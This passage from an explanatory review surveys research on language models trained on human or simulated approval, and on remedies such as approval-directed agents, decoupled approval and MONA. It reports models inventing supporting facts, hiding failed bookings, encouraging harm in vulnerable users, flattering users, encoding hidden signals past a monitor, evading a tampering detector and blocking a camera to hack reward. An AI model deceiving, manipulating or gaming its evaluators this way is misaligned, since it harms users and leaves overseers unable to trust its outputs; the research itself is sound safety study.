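The models' correctness hardly changed. On the passages, an evaluator guessing at random would be wrong half the time, so people did worse than chance after the first kind of training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier either.

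The trained model invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. Before training, it sometimes defended one answer at first and the other by the end, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments were more consistent, whether or not they were true.

After training, the model's programs became more tangled, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests. In one example, a program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the official tests, but its structure was clear enough for evaluators to find the error easily.

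Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from a reward that did not reliably match correctness, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later set out to build on the experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The code cut off the passages after a few hundred words, although most were several thousand words long. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that at least 86% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all.

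A model in this position can still learn to sound right, even though it has almost no way to learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models picked the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then corrected the general reward model set-up, one of the three. They used the newer Llama 3.1, supplied full passages, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell while the reward rose. The missing text therefore had a large effect, but may not have been the only cause of the original result.

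Wen's team replied that they had limited the information by design, because real evaluators also judge without seeing everything. The published paper does not mention this. Chandna and colleagues found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

The criticism is convincing for ordinary training, since no sensible developer would hide the passage from both the model and its judge. But the original experiment still supports a narrower claim, because when the reward model could not see the passage, training produced arguments that misled real people who were trying to get the answer right.

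### Approval from simulated users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training a model on ratings from its own users, rather than from paid raters, can teach it to mislead. Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training, and had it talk to users played by other language models. The simulated users rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the model to produce more of what got a thumbs up and less of what got a thumbs down. They then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

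| Situation | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tempted by drugs, theft or violence talks to a chatbot therapist | Support for the temptation | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Hearing nothing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user can't decide whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
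| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

At the start, the model behaved well in nearly all of these situations. It found the new behaviour within a few rounds, only through random variation in its own answers. Larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same direction.

Few real users would approve of a therapist encouraging a relapse, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with mixed populations. Most users now rewarded sound advice, and as few as 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. A short description of each user hinted at which group they belonged to. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable 2% and continued to give everyone else sound advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not reveal that the vulnerable users were gullible.

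A hypothetical example shows why training on human approval favours giving harmful encouragement only to vulnerable users. Suppose ordinary users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while vulnerable users approve of sound advice 30% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 × 80 + 0.02 × 30 = 79.0% |
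| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 90 = 11.6% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 0.98 × 80 + 0.02 × 90 = 80.2% |

A model that can tell the two groups apart does best, but average approval rises by only 1.2 points, which a developer might take for a welcome improvement.

Standard tests might not reveal the change either. Williams and colleagues ran published tests for toxic language and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree), and the trained models often scored no worse than the original. When only 2% of users had been vulnerable during training, the difference in scores disappeared.

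### Safeguards that worked only partly

The team tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting did not fall by much. The models did score better on the published safety tests, so the remedy could have reassured a developer without solving the problem.

In the second, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed harmful ones before the model trained on them. The researchers tried a simple instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to suggest that the user might not want to travel, perhaps because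 of the weather. This also avoided a bad rating, and a judge reading one conversation at a time had little reason to object.

These results depend on simulated users whose tastes the researchers largely chose. They show what training does when some users reward harmful answers, but not how many such users exist. Williams and colleagues admit that the third setting is unrealistic because users who tried the harmful thing always found it pleasant. They answer the general objection with the 2% result, which shows that a small minority of such users is enough for a model to learn harmful behavior. This is a good answer if the model has some clue about which users belong to the minority.

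A model rarely has any information about the particular paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information about them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings from ChatGPT users contributed to a failure in the product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

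OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a shorter statement published a few days earlier, the company had admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

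This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gave no results for a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

In the review before release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. User trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. They therefore miss much the same problems as the training reward, and a model that had learned to please users would be expected to pass them.

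OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and treat problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to stop a release even when user trials look good. None of the changes it listed would remove user ratings from training.

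### What people reward

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models of the GPT-4o generation endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up either to side with them or to disagree. People who talked to the agreeable version felt more in the right afterwards, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it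 again.

Another experiment varied what people believed about the source of the advice. They trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much. Some participants called the agreeable chatbot objective or fair, so a warning label may not help.

The participants were all in the United States. The main experiments compared agreement with disagreement and had no neutral version, because Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral answers as support. They also didn't train a model on the ratings, but they showed that people's ratings would reward agreement, the step Williams and colleagues had to simulate.

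Anthropic has looked for something similar in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automatic classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the model's, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

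The team also analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than average. When the text showed that harm had actually occurred, ratings were still above average if users had come to believe something false, but well below average if they had acted against their values, often because they had noticed and regretted it. One group of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me".

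People rated the model lower for harm they could see and higher for harm they couldn't, which fits the worry about deception rather well. But the evidence is indirect, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a better answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

Developers don't usually train directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, Anthropic's name for a reward model fitted to preferences. This one was supposed to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers of these three kinds, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model choose the best from larger and larger samples, which selects more strongly for high scores. The share of harmful answers among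 those chosen barely changed as the samples grew. The preference model neither favoured harmful answers, as seemed possible from the ratings, nor reliably discouraged them.

### Training on simulated audiences

Advertisers and politicians also seek approval, which they can measure in sales and votes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each task, GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who chose between two messages. One method trained the model on the winning message. A second method also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

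GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or harmful content. The results below are for the second method. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the original.

| Task and model | Gain against the original | Messages with false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
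| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons across both training methods, although the models had been instructed to stay truthful. The exceptions were Llama's false claims on social media, which decreased with both methods while its posts became more popular. In sales, Qwen made more false claims but gained almost nothing from them. Competition for approval often made these models less honest, but dishonesty was not the only way to win approval and did not always help.

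El and Zou checked one result with real people. Participants who saw pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This suggests that the simulated shoppers shared some of real shoppers' tastes. It doesn't show that false claims caused the preference, and the researchers didn't run a similar check with real voters or social media users.

A simulation by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a simpler example of an audience that changes. A system that recommended political content learned to polarize its users with early suggestions, because polarized users were easier to satisfy later. The system gained by changing its evaluators' tastes, an effect that the experiments with sales pitches and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings did not measure. But the researchers wrote the rule for how opinions changed. The simulation shows that an ordinary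 learning algorithm can find and use such a rule, but it is not evidence that real opinions follow the rule or are as easy to change.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured deception in conversations between models, such as a seller describing a house to a buyer. Its main measure compares what the listener ends up believing with the facts, so it can detect misleading omissions as well as lies. The models tested, all now superseded, were deceptive in about 26% of their turns without being told to deceive. Models trained with RLHF averaged 43%.

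The second figure shows that RLHF had not removed deception, but it is weak evidence that RLHF caused it. Sellers have a reason to mislead, and the models may have learned to imitate them during pretraining. The clearest sign that rewards matter is that when the team penalized false beliefs in the listener during training, deception fell by 77.6% compared with other instruction-trained models.

### What current models can do to people

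The training experiments used weak models, which may fail to influence their evaluators even with a strong incentive to do so. Newer studies measure how much capable models can persuade people when instructed to, but they don't show that training on approval would make a model try to persuade its evaluators.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems persuaded them more reliably than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters did, even when the human experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

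Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A rater with three minutes would struggle to check so many facts, so this skill could matter for evaluation even if most of the facts are true.

Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation directly in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, on public policy, finance and health. They gave the model a hidden goal in two conditions, telling it in one to use manipulative techniques and in the other not to deceive or invent facts. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. Participants reported their beliefs before and after, and then decided whether to commit themselves to an action and to spend money.

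The model could use manipulative techniques when told to, and it changed what people believed and did. But how often it used these techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, and results differed between subjects and countries. A developer who only counts manipulative phrases may therefore misjudge the danger. The second condition is closer to a model's natural behaviour, but the researchers still gave the model the goal of changing someone's mind. Neither condition shows what the model would do if its only goal were a good rating.

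### Coercion, deception and reshaping

None of the training experiments produced a model that threatened its evaluator, but this is only mildly reassuring because the models had no means of carrying out a threat. They wrote answers, posts or programs, and the most powerful tool any of them had was a booking system that didn't work. It is still an open question whether training on approval could teach an agent with access to someone's accounts to use that access against them.

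The evidence for deception is much better. In three separate lines of work, with different tasks and training methods, models learned to invent supporting facts, hide failures and make false claims. The cause is especially clear in the booking experiment, where the simulated user never saw the failed booking and punished the model for mentioning it. The weakness of this evidence is that most of the experiments relied mainly on simulated audiences. Wen and colleagues used real evaluators, but their training set-up was more flawed than the others.

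There is little evidence that training on human approval leads models to reshape people's preferences. Sycophancy mostly exploits a liking for agreement that people already have, so the GPT-4o update looks more like gaming than tampering. Cheng's participants judged their own conduct differently after one conversation, but the researchers had designed the chatbot to agree with participants and measured no lasting change in what people valued. In the recommender simulation, the system reshaped users' preferences to increase later reward, but those users followed a programmed rule. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where early influence could increase later reward, but the training was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two steps.

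To find out whether training reshapes people, researchers would need to reward a model over weeks of contact with the same person and measure that person's standards before, during and after. They would also need a comparison group whose model received no such reward. The study would be slow, and if training does reshape people, it would also be hard to justify ethically.

### Habits or plans

Selection by reward is enough to explain all of these training results. The models produced slightly different answers, some earned more approval, and training made those more common. A model could learn to say that a booking succeeded without predicting how the user will rate that answer.

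Williams and colleagues let one of their trained therapy models reason privately in writing before it answered. With vulnerable users, it often reasoned about steering or deceiving them, but nearly always claimed that this was for their own good. It rarely stated a harmful aim openly. The training had never rewarded written reasoning, so the approval of past answers seems to have affected how the model justified new ones. But written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer, and the researchers thought that the model might be making excuses for behaviour it had already learned.

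Wen and colleagues tested their approval-trained models with a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. The probe did little better than guessing at identifying flawed programs, although a similar one had identified them almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its code. The approval-trained models may have had no internal record of misleading anyone, as one would expect if the behavior were a habit, or the probe may have failed to detect it.

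A better test would vary what a model believes its human raters like and see whether its behaviour changes to match. The July 2026 experiments on o3 did this with an automatic code grader, and the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The experiments with human and simulated raters didn't do this, so they can't show whether a model trained on approval is thinking about the people who give it.

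## Training methods that remove the gain from influencing the evaluator

The models in these experiments learned to mislead people because doing so earned approval, whether they did it by habit or by plan. Several researchers have tried to keep approval as the training signal while removing the reward for influencing the person who gives it. Their methods still rely on a person's judgment of what the agent does, but change which of the agent's actions that judgment can reward. Other remedies score plans with the current reward function, with feedback from a world the agent has not influenced, or with the agent's own beliefs.

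### Approval-directed agents

In December 2014 Paul Christiano, later the lead author of the work on learning from human preferences, proposed an agent called Arthur with a human overseer called Hugh, in an essay that the website Arbital hosts as *Approval directed agents*. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

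Suppose the bakery owner's agent could threaten to wipe her accounts unless she gives it five stars. The two kinds of agent would value the threat differently:

$$\text{reward maximizer: }\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{rating received}\mid \text{agent makes the threat}\big]$$

$$\text{approval-directed agent: }\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{her rating of the threat, on reflection}\big]$$

The first value is high because a frightened owner types five, while the second is very low because anyone who calmly considers a plan to threaten her will reject it.

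Christiano also describes a version in which the AI, Arthur, learns from ratings that his human overseer, Hugh, enters after Arthur acts. Like AIXI, a clever Arthur would eventually work out that "approval" means whatever Hugh types in. But Christiano argues that Arthur would not try to manipulate the entries, because he only predicts them and picks the action with the highest predicted rating. The separation between predicting ratings and influencing them is imperfect, because what Hugh types later depends on what Arthur does now, so Arthur must also predict his own behavior. Christiano thought this version was much better than AIXI but would not have used it where the stakes were high.

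Such an agent does only what looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so at chess it would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano's answer to this limitation is that Hugh rarely has to actually rate anything, so Arthur can predict the ratings Hugh would give if he had hours to spare, powerful computers and many assistants. Approval-directed agents could also help Hugh oversee stronger successors. If Hugh were apathetic and skimmed the proposals, Christiano expected the agent to be lackadaisical rather than to aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values.

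Hugh still has to choose his ratings carefully. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead subtracts 100 points for driving onto a bridge that collapses (a number invented for illustration), the expected rating is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, and Arthur looks for another road.

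### When the proposal itself sways the overseer

An approval-directed agent can't gain from a threat's effect on its owner, but it can gain from a proposal that she rates too highly. Christiano raised this objection himself in *Abstract approval-direction* (2015). He wrote that the incentive to manipulate now applies only when somebody shows the action to a person, but that the agent will choose actions so that "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment". He acknowledged that some researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

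One of Christiano's replies, already in the 2014 essay, was to apply the rule inside the agent as well, so that Arthur would perform each calculation because Hugh would approve of it. Hugh would reject a search for proposals that exploit his mistakes, so Arthur would never begin one. This is attractive if programmers design the agent's reasoning step by step, but Hugh can misjudge a calculation too, and nobody chooses the individual steps inside a trained neural network. Christiano at first doubted that searching over such black boxes could produce approval-directed agents, though he later became more optimistic.

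He also wanted to keep the imagined reflection short and ordinary, such as a few hours at a desk, because a person who thinks for a thousand years might come to care about very different things. This limits how far reflection can change Hugh, but a well-made proposal may change him in a minute.

The most important reply concerns what the overseer knows. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond and the agent has to choose a box. To rate the choice well, the overseer needs to know which box is more likely to contain the diamond given the agent's evidence, not where the diamond actually is. Christiano concluded that an overseer has to know everything the agent knows and nothing more, and hoped that AI assistants could make this possible.

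Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes this condition as a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents, because even an overseer who is smarter than the agent may fail to reward it for doing its best. Rewarding the agent for informative explanations could help, but Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this is difficult when a good explanation lowers the rating. In the invented example of the market study, the version with a hidden gap looked worth 8.4 to the owner, and the version that flagged the gap was worth 5. A bonus for explaining the gap would therefore have to exceed 3.4 points for the agent to gain by being honest. The owner would also have to recognize the informative explanation, which she can't do if she doesn't know that a file is missing.

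### Acting on one choice and judging another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind turned part of Christiano's idea into a training rule. They start from a simple but impractical procedure in which the agent describes an action to a person, waits for her score, and only then acts. Even if the action would corrupt all her later scores, she has already scored this one before it could affect her judgment.

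Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. Its mathematical setting, the corrupt-feedback decision process, comes from a companion paper, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*. It extends the older model in which a corruption function distorts reward. At each step the agent carries out an action a and also sends the evaluator a query k, which asks about some possible action. Her true answer is δ(s, k), but the agent receives

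$$\tilde d=c\big(s',\,k,\,\delta(s,k)\big)$$

where s′ is the state of the world after the action. The action can change s′, and s′ includes the evaluator's state of mind, so the action can change the answer. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on addictive games because her preferences then become easier to satisfy.

In ordinary training k and a are the same, so the agent learns how good an action was from a score that the action may already have corrupted. Decoupled approval separates them:

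1. The agent draws an action a from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws another action k from the same policy, and the evaluator scores how good k would be in the present situation.
3. Training makes k more or less likely according to her score and does nothing directly to a.

The update is the REINFORCE rule with the judged action in place of the action taken:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$$

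The evaluator's score should already allow for long-term consequences, so the agent maximizes it one step at a time and ignores later scores.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of the separation. An agent currently does honest work half the time and tampers the other half. Honest work deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 points to whatever score comes next.

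| Action the evaluator judges | Average score in ordinary training | Average score with decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| Tampering | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

Ordinary training favours tampering by 9 points. With decoupling, tampering raises both scores equally, and honest work keeps its true lead of 1 point.

The general proof assumes that corruption adds an amount that depends on the state of the world but not on the query, so that the agent receives δ(s, k) + c(s′). The average update is then

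$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde d\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[c(s')\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The second term splits into a product because the agent drew a and k independently. Its last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1. The average update therefore equals the average update from uncorrupted scores. A single large corruption can still push the policy the wrong way at one step, but these errors cancel on average.

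The same algebra applies to a bribe that makes the owner give five stars to everything. Her ratings then contain no information, but they also give bribery no advantage over other actions. If the agent bribed her all the time, it would stop learning.

Uesato and colleagues stress that the method works even if the evaluator doesn't recognize tampering. The agent doesn't learn to avoid tampering, and may still do it by accident or because it happens to be a step toward something else.

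### Scores made of blocks

The team tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which the agent can tamper with all feedback. The world stores each score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading. The blocks stand in for a human evaluator, and moving them represents changing her preferences or reports.

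In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each and can then open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the stored score ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
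| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row serves as a baseline, since it gained nothing by moving the blocks and presumably just bumped into them. The better decoupled agent moved them no more often.

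Most of the improvement came from switching to approval and optimizing it one step at a time. Agents trained this way without decoupling did not seek out the blocks, but threw the ones they came across while gathering apples. For agents trained with policy gradients, decoupling then cut tampering from 18% to 6% and hardly changed the true score. Each figure is an average of only two training runs, though tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs for all agents except the ordinary ones.

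The Q-learning version needs an extra correction because it updates the values of some actions more often than others. Without this correction, the tampering rate was 19%, and Uesato and colleagues found a case in which the method converges to tampering.

Detecting tampering may not solve the problem, because an agent can learn to evade the detector. The detector fired in 98% of episodes with an ordinary agent it had not seen before. But when the researchers trained an agent against it, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

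The approval in these experiments came from a neural network, not a person. The team had trained the network on the true rewards, over roughly 100 million steps of experience per agent. The results therefore support the claim about physical corruption of a score, but the experiments did not test persuasion. A human evaluator would also have to judge actions that never happened, which may be harder than judging finished work.

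### An action that raises its own score

The proof fails if corruption depends on the query. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if taking it raises that action's own score. Suppose the agent can deliver a glossy, empty market study with a lecture arguing that gloss shows quality. The study deserves a score of 0, and an honest one deserves 1. The lecture raises the owner's score for glossy studies by 10 points and doesn't change her score for honest ones.

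If the agent delivers the glossy study half the time, queries about it score 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, while queries about honest studies still score 1. Training then makes the glossy study more common, which raises its average score further. But if the agent delivers it less than 10% of the time, its average score stays below 1 and the agent eventually stops delivering it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method may work in such cases if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave a rigorous treatment to later work.

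Rarity gives no protection when the proposal itself persuades. If the owner reads a description of a clean twenty-page study, she may score it at 8.4 without the agent having carried out anything at all. Her mistake b(k) belongs to the query, so the average update contains the extra term

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

which has no reason to be zero. Independent sampling cannot remove it, and Christiano's objection to his own proposal applies in full.

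### An operator in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter tried to limit when an agent can gain from influence in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). Their boxed myopic agent is an idealized learner, similar to AIXI, that works in episodes. An operator sits in a sealed room with the agent's computer and enters its rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent seeks to maximize only the current episode's rewards.

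The agent could gain power in the outside world only through the operator, because nothing else leaves the room. By the time she leaves and acts on the agent's suggestions, the agent has already received its last reward of that episode. Money, computers and allies in the outside world therefore can't increase the reward it is maximizing.

The room does not protect the operator, who is the evaluator for the whole episode. The agent still gains if it deceives, flatters or frightens her. In an episode with many steps, it can even win her trust early and exploit it later.

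The agent must also learn that nothing outside the room can affect its reward. A theory in which later events outside the room determine the reward could fit its experience equally well, much as the camera and box hypotheses predicted the same numbers. Cohen and his co-authors have the agent favour theories that need little memory, and assume that modelling the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room. The agent explores by letting a human mentor choose its actions. Under these assumptions, they prove that, with high probability, the agent eventually stops seeking outside power. The proof covers long-run behaviour and guarantees little about the early episodes of a real system.

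### One step at a time, with a forecast

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shortened the agent's horizon to a single step. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Where ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with later rewards, MONA replaces those with the overseer's own forecast of how useful the action will be:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

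Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from an overseer who can see why each step makes sense, not from finding out which actions eventually led to reward.

Suppose the bakery owner's agent writes a study every month for a year. If its March study makes her easier to please, ordinary training over the whole year credits that study with her generous ratings from April to December. MONA credits it only with its own rating and her forecast of its usefulness, so the agent gets no reward for making her easier to please later. Ordinary RLHF on single answers already has this short horizon, so MONA matters mainly for agents trained over many steps.

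Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as earning high reward in a way the designers would not want, and they distinguish single-step from multi-step hacking. In multi-step hacking, at least two steps are jointly necessary for the reward. They use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because no path leads from those to the score it maximizes. They also state that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

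Unlike decoupled approval, MONA scores the action that the agent really took. An action that corrupts its own score at once therefore still pays.

### What MONA changed in three experiments

Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older language model. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. This resembles an evaluator who relies on the agent for part of her evidence.

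With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did poorly on good tests that the model never saw. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better. Both methods used the same training rewards, and the pattern held over ten runs of each. The task is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

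In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

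Ordinary training exceeded that limit, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. The model had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same income and expenses more gloomily for an English applicant, whom the data marked for rejection, than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary model's performance collapsed, while the MONA model's stayed the same.

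The experiment shows that ordinary training can build a hidden channel between two steps, and that MONA removed the incentive to build it. It is less clear that monitoring teaches models to hide things. In one run the researchers reversed the monitor's sign by mistake and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden signal. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

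The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers wanted one box in the hole, and the camera ended the episode when it detected one going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes into the hole for double the reward. The MONA agent pushed in only one box. When the researchers started training from an agent that always used this trick, it unlearned the trick under MONA about as fast as a new agent learned the task, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering it.

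The approval in the grid came from a program that knew the ideal behaviour. With more random errors in that approval, one-step agents failed the task more often, and agents needed to look further ahead to succeed. Even with large errors, some horizon gave good performance without cheating, but nobody training a real system would know in advance which one.

The team also ran a series of auctions between two agents, expecting ordinary training to produce collusion. The agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

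### Approval that looks at results

Letting the overseer see what happens next may improve her forecast, but it can also bring back the hidden signal. In the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The agent being trained, though still optimizing one step at a time, quickly learned to set the tone of its summaries so that the fixed copy used nationality without any sign of doing so.

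The same could happen with a person. If the owner judged each study by the profits from whatever she decided after reading it, the agent would gain by influencing her decisions. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a more expert forecaster can also bring the problem back. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and lead the overseer to approve the summary without knowing why. The approval has to reflect whether a plan seems good to someone who understands it. Farquhar and colleagues left to later work the question of which way of producing that approval best balances safety and creativity in realistic settings.

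### What the short horizon costs

In theory, MONA finds the best possible policy if its forecasts are perfect, and does at least as well as an expert if it uses her forecasts of how she herself would continue. Real forecasts are worse, and MONA gives up brilliant plans that nobody understands along with harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players until the game was over, so an overseer is unlikely to have approved it in advance.

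For this reason they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They expected it to become worthwhile when people can no longer tell whether an agent's plans are good, or when even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable.

Developers also have to choose how much work counts as one step. If a whole market study is one step, hiding the failed file happens within that step, and MONA does not prevent it. Nor does it prevent flattery within a single answer. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but they leave more of the planning to the overseer.

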